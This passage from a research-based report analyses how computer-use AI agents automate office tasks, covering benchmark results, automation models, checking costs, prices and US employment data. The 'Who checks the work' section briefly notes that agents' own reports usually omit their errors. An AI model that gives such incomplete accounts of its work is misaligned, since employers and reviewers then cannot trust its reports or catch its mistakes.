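The agent still needed the screen, though. When Yang and colleagues swapped the screenshot agent for a much weaker one and kept the main agent the same, the share of tasks completed fell from 26.9% to 18.5%. The same swap made almost no difference on the original, short OSWorld tasks. A long task is more likely to include at least one step that can only be done through the screen, and failing that step can make the whole task fail. A version limited to typed commands completed 15.7%, but it also lacked the helper agents and the final check, so the lack of screen access may explain only part of its lower score.

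Most of the remaining failures had other causes. Yang and colleagues reviewed the 79 tasks their agent did not complete perfectly and attributed the problems in 38 of them mainly to a wrong value or a misread instruction. Reliable screen use therefore looks less central to automation than it is in the argument. At firms whose software can be controlled through code, agents could take over work before they can use a mouse well. Agents that do use a mouse well could still get the work wrong at any firm.

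### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists usually study automation by treating production as a set of independent tasks, which Demirer, Horton and colleagues call the "workhorse framework". A payroll clerk's tasks, for instance, are collecting timesheets, entering hours, correcting errors, answering staff questions and approving the final run.

Suppose agents partly automate the job, taking over nine tenths of the clerk's 40 hours. What used to be a week's output now needs four hours of the clerk's time, so in a full week the clerk can produce up to ten times as much. If *s* is the share of hours that agents take over, the limit is

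output per worker = 1 / (1 − *s*)

times the old level. It is 2 at 50%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. At 99% the firm still needs a clerk, and only at 100% does it need none.

The tenfold figure also assumes that the agents' work takes up none of the clerk's time. If the clerk spends six minutes checking each hour's worth of work the agents take over, checking adds 3.6 hours to the clerk's remaining four, and output rises to 5.3 times its original level. If checking takes 20 minutes per hour's worth of work, output rises to only 2.5 times that level.

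The number of jobs that remain depends on demand. If ten clerks at a payroll firm each become ten times as productive, the firm needs only one of them to do the same amount of work as before. If lower prices bring in three times the work, it needs three, and if they bring in ten times the work, it needs all ten. Researchers describe a task as exposed when AI could do it or greatly speed it up. The clerks are 90% exposed in all three cases, so we can't predict from exposure alone how many would lose their jobs.

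Firms also redraw jobs when they adopt AI. A firm might give the tasks left over from several clerks' jobs to a specialist or add them to a manager's job. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that studies relating exposure to AI to job outcomes can err in either direction if they ignore this redesign. The only way to correct the error is to measure how firms have rearranged the work.

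The order of the tasks also matters. Suppose agents can do five steps of a ten-step process, and each handover takes the worker six minutes of briefing and checking. If the five steps come in a row, the worker hands over only once, but if they alternate with steps that only the worker can do, there are five handovers, which take half an hour. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds in data on real jobs that the steps AI carries out tend to come in chains, and that AI is used less in jobs where the steps suited to it are scattered. Two jobs with the same exposure can therefore end up with very different amounts of automation.

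### Weak links

In some work, one badly done task ruins the whole product. The economist Michael Kremer built a model of production on this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies the qualities of the tasks instead of adding them, so if one task out of ten has a quality of zero, the product is worth nothing even if the other nine are perfect.

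*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to machines that take over some of a worker's tasks. The worker has a fixed amount of time, so each task a machine takes over leaves more time for the others.

In an example with invented numbers, a worker has two tasks. If the worker spends half a day on each, both reach a quality of 0.7, and the result is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If the worker spends the whole day on one task, it reaches 0.9. A machine can do either task at quality *m*.

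| Who does the work | Value of the result | Best when *m* is |
|---|---|---|
| Worker does both tasks | 0.49 | Below 0.54 |
| Machine does one, worker does one | 0.9 × *m* | Between 0.54 and 0.90 |
| Machine does both tasks | *m* × *m* | Above 0.90 |

A machine with a quality of 0.6 is worse than the worker at both tasks, but the firm still gains by giving it one of them, because the worker then does the other much better. The machine should take the second task only once its quality reaches 0.9, because the worker now spends all day on that task. As *m* rises smoothly, the division of work stays the same for long stretches and then a whole task moves to the machine, so full automation requires a much higher *m* than partial automation. Gans and Goldfarb also find that a firm may need to automate several tasks at once to gain from automating any of them.

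Workers' pay can rise while automation is partial. In the example, each improvement in the worker's remaining task counts for more, because the model multiplies it by the machine's 0.8 instead of the worker's own 0.7. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another in this way, exposure measures, which add up tasks one by one, overstate how many workers AI would displace. The model fits a contract, where one wrong clause can ruin the deal, better than a stack of unrelated invoices.

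However, the table leaves out wages, and including them weakens the conclusion. With *m* at 0.8, the machine alone produces 0.64, and the machine and worker together produce 0.72. An employer who dismisses the worker loses 11% of the value but saves the whole salary. Many employers would accept that loss, so agents can displace workers well before they match workers' performance.

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti extend the weak-link idea to the whole economy. If tasks depend on one another, the ones that improve most slowly hold back total output, and making the rest nearly free adds only a limited amount. The same formula, 1 / (1 − *s*), gives a rough limit. If AI made half of all work free and the other half didn't change, output could at most double.

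However, a weak link need not stay weak. Epoch AI dropped a chart-making task from its test of how well agents do its own staff's work because agents had become good enough at it. Telephone switching was a similar case. It affected so many other parts of the business that automatic equipment at first paid off only in large markets, but the equipment spread to others as the technology improved and the areas served grew.

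How long the partial stage lasts depends on how far apart a job's easiest and hardest tasks are. If the easiest task requires a time horizon of 15 minutes and the hardest requires 40 hours, the difference is 7.3 doublings. That would take about 26 months at the recent software pace of 3.6 months per doubling, or 51 months at the older pace of seven months. This calculation doesn't account for workers concentrating more on the remaining tasks, which would lengthen the partial stage, or employers wanting to save a salary, which would shorten it.

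### Twenty tasks a day

The multiplication in Kremer's model also applies to reliability. If an agent does 20 tasks a day, gets each one right 98% of the time and makes its errors independently, the chance of a day with no errors is

0.98<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.67

The agent would make at least one mistake on a third of its days, and about 100 mistakes in a 250-day working year. To get through 99% of days without a mistake, it would have to get 99.95% of tasks right.

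People make mistakes too, so zero errors is the wrong standard for agents. An agent that gets 98% of tasks right is as accurate as many people whom firms already employ. But firms know roughly where an experienced employee tends to make mistakes, and the employee can often tell them which cases were doubtful.

Agents' errors are not independent in practice. In the office tests by Artificial Analysis, models often got the same items wrong on every attempt. This can help an employer, because less of the work needs checking. Suppose an agent makes all its errors on one of its 20 daily tasks, which it gets wrong 40% of the time. Its average success rate is still 98%, and the share of error-free days drops to 60%. But a person who knows which task it is has to check only that one, rather than all 20 as they would if the errors were independent.

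### Who checks the work

Suppose a person needs *H* minutes to do a task and *c* minutes to check the agent's version, and does the task again from scratch if the agent failed. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the task takes the person an average of

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *H*

minutes. The agent saves time only if *c* is smaller than *p* × *H*. On a 96-minute task with a ten-minute check, an agent that succeeds 42% of the time cuts the person's share to about 66 minutes, which is a useful saving from an agent that fails more often than not.

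As *p* approaches 100%, the person's time per task falls to *c*, the ten minutes spent checking the agent's work. Better agents reduce rework, but someone still checks every task until the employer decides to stop.

That decision depends on what a missed error costs. Skipping the check makes sense when

(1 − *p*) × loss from a missed error < cost of the check

If checking an agent's work costs $5 per task, an employer can leave a 98% reliable agent unchecked when a typical error costs less than $250. At 99.9% reliability, the limit rises to $5,000. If an error would send $50,000 to the wrong account, the agent would need to be 99.99% reliable. Full automation should therefore come first in tasks where mistakes cost little or are easy to undo, and the difficulty of the task may have little to do with it.

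Some errors are also hard to see. Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) describes a task in which agents book vaccinations for a patient named Jeniffer. GPT-5.6 Sol typed "Jennifer" on four forms, and the website accepted them all and confirmed the booking. Claude Opus 4.7 counted three hepatitis B doses and marked the course complete, although the doses were too close together and the rules called for a fourth. Simular chose the example and sells Sai, a competing agent, but the example still shows that a reviewer can't catch such errors by glancing at the confirmation page. The reviewer has to go back to the medical record and the dosing rules, which repeats a good part of the original task.

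An AI checker would be the natural solution, since agents' own reports usually omit their errors, but the one Yang and colleagues built approved 68 of the 76 flawed results it examined. It receives only the instruction and the saved result, so the first agent's account of its work can't affect the decision, and it can send the work back up to three times. In one case it did detect that only 8 of 14 events had reached the calendar.

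An employer could learn almost nothing from the checker's approval. Of the 105 results that reached the checker, 29 (28%) were fully correct, compared with 28 (29%) of the 96 it finally approved. The checker may still have improved the work by sending some of it back, since completion was 23.1% without it and 26.9% with it, a difference of four tasks. It judged results poorly mainly because it used the same sources as the agent it was checking and tended to interpret them the same way, so it reached the same wrong answer. A checker with access to independent information, such as a bank balance that has to match, should do better.

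Routine work could also require less checking. According to Simular, Sai stores a finished task as code that runs the same way every time. If this works as described, a person could check the script carefully once and then use it for hundreds of invoices, until the invoice format changes. Less checking would be needed because an agent would no longer have to judge each invoice, but this would not help with work in which every case is different.

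### What a completed task costs

At the June 2026 prices in *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $351 per completed task, excluding the cost of identifying failures. The median task takes a person 1.6 hours, or $48 of labor at an illustrative $30 an hour. The agent would have been cheaper only if the employee cost more than about $220 an hour.

Newer figures are very different. In the table, the hourly labor cost at which an agent and a person break even is the cost per attempt divided by the binary completion rate and then by 1.6 hours. The costs per attempt for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 come from Simular, but their completion rates come from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard.

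| Agent | Cost per attempt | Binary completion | Cost per completed task | Break-even labor cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, screenshots, June | $72 | 20.6% | $351 | $220 |
| Opus 4.8 in StateAct, July | $7.80 | 26.9% | $29 | $18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $26.62 | 27.3% | $97 | $61 |
| Opus 5 | $23.70 | 31.4% | $75 | $47 |
| Sai, August | $15.70 | 28.3% | $56 | $35 |
| Sai, October, on OSWorld 2.1 | $14.34 | 41.7% | $34 | $21 |

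The largest drop came when Yang and colleagues cut the cost of a completed task about twelvefold with the same model, Opus 4.8, mostly by having it do the work through code. An employer who had forecast costs from June's price and the expected pace of model progress would have been far too high within weeks.

Sai's improvement between August and October is less certain. The October run used a newer release of the benchmark, and Steel.dev warns that scores from different releases are hard to compare because tasks and grading change. At its maximum effort setting, Opus 5 has leaderboard entries at 31.4% and 44.3%. Simular lists the partial score from the higher entry as Opus 5's result on OSWorld 2.1, so the new release probably accounts for much of that gap. Sai gained about as many points, so the new release may explain much of its improvement too. At Sai's August completion rate and October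 price, a completed task would cost $51. If the new release mainly repaired faulty scoring, though, $34 is the better estimate.

Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026) reports the lowest price per attempt, $1.46, but does not report a binary completion rate. If the model completed a quarter of the tasks, roughly the share Sol completed with a similar partial score, each completed task would cost about $6.

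These figures leave out the cost of checking the agent's work. Based on its October results, Sai saves an average of $20 of labor per attempt at $30 an hour (41.7% of $48) and costs $14.34 to run, which leaves $5.66 for checking. That pays for about 11 minutes of a person's time, or 25 seconds for each of the roughly 27 checkpoints in a task. StateAct leaves about ten minutes for checking, and Navigator n2, with the same guess of a quarter, leaves about 21. The price of running an agent has fallen so far that whether it saves money now depends on how long a person takes to check its work.

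The comparison is also somewhat too favorable to the agents, because they complete mostly the shorter tasks. If the tasks they finish would take a person an average of one hour instead of 1.6, each completed task saves only $30. StateAct would then roughly break even before any checking, and Sai would lose money. But $30 an hour is low for some of this work, and an expensive specialist's time is worth saving even at August's prices.

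### Speed

In 2025, agents were so slow that their cost hardly mattered. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) report in *OSWorld-Human* that an agent needed 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which takes a typical user less than 30 seconds. They timed Agent S2, then the leading open-source system, on 37 OSWorld tasks. One of them, creating a user account with limited access, took over 40 minutes.

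Calls to a large model, which planned each step and then reviewed the result, took up between 75% and 94% of this time, while clicking and typing took up very little. Each call included the history of all earlier steps, so late steps could take three times as long as early ones.

Abhyankar and colleagues also wrote out an efficient human route for each of the 369 OSWorld tasks and compared 16 agents with it. Even the leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. The best agent completed 42.5% of tasks but scored only 17.4% on the strictest measure, which also penalizes wasted steps.

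Agents are now often faster than people. In simulations by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per *OSWorld 2.0* task, compared with a human median of 96 minutes. Artificial Analysis estimates 1.5 minutes per office task for Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, 7.8 for Claude Opus 5.5 and an hour for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. It calculates these times from how much text each model produces and how fast, so they leave out time spent waiting for programs to respond.

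An agent's speed matters most when a person has to wait for it. An agent that helps during a phone call has to respond within seconds, while one that files expense claims overnight can take an hour over each. A slow agent takes up little staff time if nobody has to watch it, and whether somebody does depends on how much the employer trusts its work.

### Knowledge, trust and responsibility

A job done entirely on a computer can still depend on knowledge that isn't recorded in any file. An accounts clerk may know that one supplier always sends a corrected invoice a week later, or that the finance director wants a call before any large payment. A drop-in worker would have to learn this as a new employee does, largely by asking. StateAct completed none of the six *OSWorld 2.0* tasks that require the agent to ask the user something, and Yang and colleagues note that their harness never prompts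 the agent to ask.

That is a fault in one design, and a developer can fix it. Learning from the answers over months is harder, as the AI Village agents' trouble with their own notes showed. But a firm that records its meetings and messages gives an agent far more material than a new employee could read. Unwritten knowledge may therefore protect jobs less as firms record more of it.

Some customers also want to deal with a person. A company deciding whether to move its pension fund may want to question someone who will still be there in five years, even if an agent wrote the whole proposal. That person then keeps the job because of the customer's preference, whatever the quality of the agent's work, and no benchmark can measure how long that preference will last.

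The law can have the same effect. In many countries, only a licensed auditor may sign an audit opinion. If the opinion is wrong, the auditor can lose the license or be sued, but an agent can't be held responsible in either way. Unless the law changes, full automation is impossible where a human signature is required, however good the agents are.

Such rules protect the role better than the number of people in it. If agents prepare the accounts and the auditor only signs them, one auditor could cover work that used to occupy a large team. If the law also requires a real review, the time it takes limits how many sets of accounts each auditor can sign. An auditor who needs two hours for each set can sign about 20 a week, however quickly the agents prepare them.

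## Use in firms and employment data

Some software companies already let agents write most of their code, and researchers have measured the results in detail. Much less is known about other offices, and most of the figures cover AI in general rather than computer-use agents.

### What people hand over

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks what people use Claude for. The June 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) pooled conversations from the chat app and Cowork, which can also operate a customer's desktop, and sorted them by what they produced. Of the work conversations, 20% produced a document or report, 9% an explanation, 7% an email draft and 6% an analysis or summary.

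People delegated more in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than in chat and Cowork. Claude's autonomy averaged 0.37 points higher there on a scale from 1 to 5, mostly because people handed over more of the work within the same kinds of task. Producing a blog post took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. The autonomy gap was still 0.26 points when both products ran a Sonnet model. Some office workers could therefore probably delegate more without waiting for a better model, although people who write blog posts in a coding tool may be unusually comfortable with delegating.

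Businesses that connect their own software to Claude also delegate a lot. In an earlier edition, from September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of this use as automation, compared with about 50% on the Claude website. But "automation" means only that the user gives an instruction and takes the result, perhaps after asking for corrections, so a manager's request for a report would count even if the manager then spent an hour rewriting it by hand.

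People stayed more involved in better-paid work. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those about tasks from the worst-paid third, and Claude also wrote more in each turn.

None of these figures measures computer use. Cowork's numbers include ordinary chat, and Claude operates the screen only when it has no faster way to do a task. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey doesn't isolate computer use either, because a firm can count as an AI user whether it has one chatbot or many agents. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that worker surveys from 2024 and 2025 put AI use among US workers at close to 50%, but that figure also covers AI of every kind.

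Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 regular Claude users, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. About 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees, so the result is weak evidence about offices in general. Respondents with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their tasks that AI can already do about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year did.

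### A company that doubled its code

Software work is a good test of whether faster tasks lead to more finished product, because agents are most advanced there. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) and did not limit spending on AI tools.

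Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company attributed about 90% of the April pull requests to AI. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

AI may not account for the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026. It could have come from better models and AI tools missing from the usage logs, or from something unrelated to AI.

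Even the 1.46 is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other methods, which compare each new user only with people who had not started yet, gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. But those methods probably understate a gain that grows with use.

The gain also depended on the age of the project. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain could be due to chance. Many offices may have more in common with the older projects because they have old systems and unwritten habits.

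The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. If AI wrote 90% of the pull requests and 32% had no human reviewer, then at least 22% were AI-written changes that no second person reviewed. These tasks were close to fully automated, though the developer who submitted the change may still have read it.

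The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so quality did not collapse, though that measure would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The company's monthly Claude Code bill per developer rose from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

### From code to finished software

Code in a merged pull request may still not reach users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows output after a developer has adopted all three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

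| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage, from 180% more commits to 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links, the human stages such as review that AI has sped up less. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code can replace very little of that effort. If code and effort have equal weight (an assumption made here for illustration), that elasticity gives

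output = (½ × code<sup>−3</sup> + ½ × effort<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

If code and human effort both start at 1, tripling the code raises output by 24%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. Larger gains require AI to take over some of the human effort, as it did with code review at the company He and colleagues studied.

The release figure may understate the benefit. A release can contain one new feature or twenty, so a developer who puts more into each release appears no more productive. Quartz (2026) also points out that code written today may ship weeks or months later, and that the study leaves out companies' internal software.

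But there is little evidence of a hidden gain in the app stores. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps had launched across four marketplaces since mid-2025, yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Either many of the extra apps were poor or users had not found them yet.

An office that produces three times as many draft reports could run into the same problem if managers have no extra time to read them. Demirer and colleagues caution that the size of the effect may be quite different outside software.

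### Missing white-collar jobs

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if white-collar employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports this estimate from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that promotes retraining. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the 1.5 million shortfall comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

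RAISE US has a stake in the subject. Its programs aim to help workers displaced by AI, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). Its report also lists higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible reasons for the gap.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the baseline, which extends an old trend by about seven years. If the baseline had grown half a percentage point a year more slowly since 2019, the gap would shrink from 1.5 million jobs to about 400,000. The drop of 700,000 doesn't depend on that trend, but it is measured from a level that the hiring boom had raised.

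The timing also rules out computer-use agents as the original cause of the decline in white-collar jobs. According to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), the main white-collar sectors have been losing jobs since late 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared. In April 2024, the best agent still passed only 12% of OSWorld's tasks. Agents may, however, be prolonging the decline.

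Output in these sectors kept growing as employment fell. Partial automation could explain this, but so could firms cutting staff they had never needed. The lack of hiring is also ambiguous, since firms can leave vacancies unfilled either because each clerk handles more work or because borrowing is expensive.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Comparing occupations helps separate the effects of AI from economy-wide changes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this with payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations mainly by how much of the work a language model could speed up, and looked at each age group separately.

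Since November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This gap was 15% in July 2025. It is mostly due to reduced hiring, and experienced workers have no comparable gap.

This is the strongest evidence here that AI is affecting employment. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer jobs, and when they allow for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. Over-hiring is a weaker explanation for this gap than for the missing 1.5 million jobs, because by November 2022 the exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to the others. The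 declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they control for education, part of it began before generative AI, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. The exposure scores also measure what language models could do, so they can't be used to separate the effect of agents from that of chatbots.

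Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, give the best reason for doubt. Using government records, they measured how much young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen relative to other industries, then subtracted the same figure for older workers. This gave a relative decline of about 16% for the young. The same calculation gives about 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18% for the 2008–09 recession and its aftermath, both before generative AI existed.

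Young workers in these jobs evidently do worse whenever hiring is weak. But in the earlier recessions, exposed industries also cut older workers, while this time older workers' employment there was flat or slightly up. That difference is consistent with an effect of AI but doesn't establish one. In a separate household survey, Meng and Chen found a decline of about 12%, which shrank to 2% and became indistinguishable from zero when they weighted each combination of occupation, state and month equally.

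Studies that observe which workplaces adopt AI should be more informative than exposure scores, but their results conflict. According to Meng and Chen, one US study found slower junior hiring at firms that adopted AI, while another linked the coding assistant Copilot to more entry-level hiring of software engineers. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no decline in early-career employment specific to workplaces that adopted AI. The Danish result is probably the strongest evidence of little effect because it compares actual use, but it may not hold for the United States. Firms that adopt AI early may also differ from others in ways that affect hiring.

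Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study by the investment firm Apollo, also detected no effect on employment across 321 occupations. This is compatible with the payroll results, because a decline among workers in their early twenties would hardly change an occupation's total. They found that real wage growth was 6.7% lower in exposed occupations, but the slowdown was concentrated among low-paid service workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found changes in employment but not in base pay, so the evidence on wages is unsettled.

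New graduates seem to be having a harder time. In a Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

### Partial and full automation in the data

Partial automation is well established in software development, where agents write most of one company's code while people still direct the work and review much of it. Other office workers also hand over drafting and summarizing, but the usage data don't show how much working time this replaces. The employment data are consistent with partial automation but can't prove it. AI probably explains some of the 19% gap among young workers, but the earlier recessions make it unsafe to attribute the whole gap to it.

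Nothing here suggests that agents have automated whole occupations on a large scale. In the payroll sample, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% overall.

Full automation would also show up late in employment figures. Suppose agents could do every task in an occupation from tomorrow, and firms stopped hiring but dismissed nobody. If 15% of the staff left each year, 61% would still be there after three years, and in the first year the data would look like an ordinary hiring slump. To detect the change sooner, researchers would need records from departments such as accounts and claims showing who did each piece of work and who checked it, like the records He and colleagues had for code.
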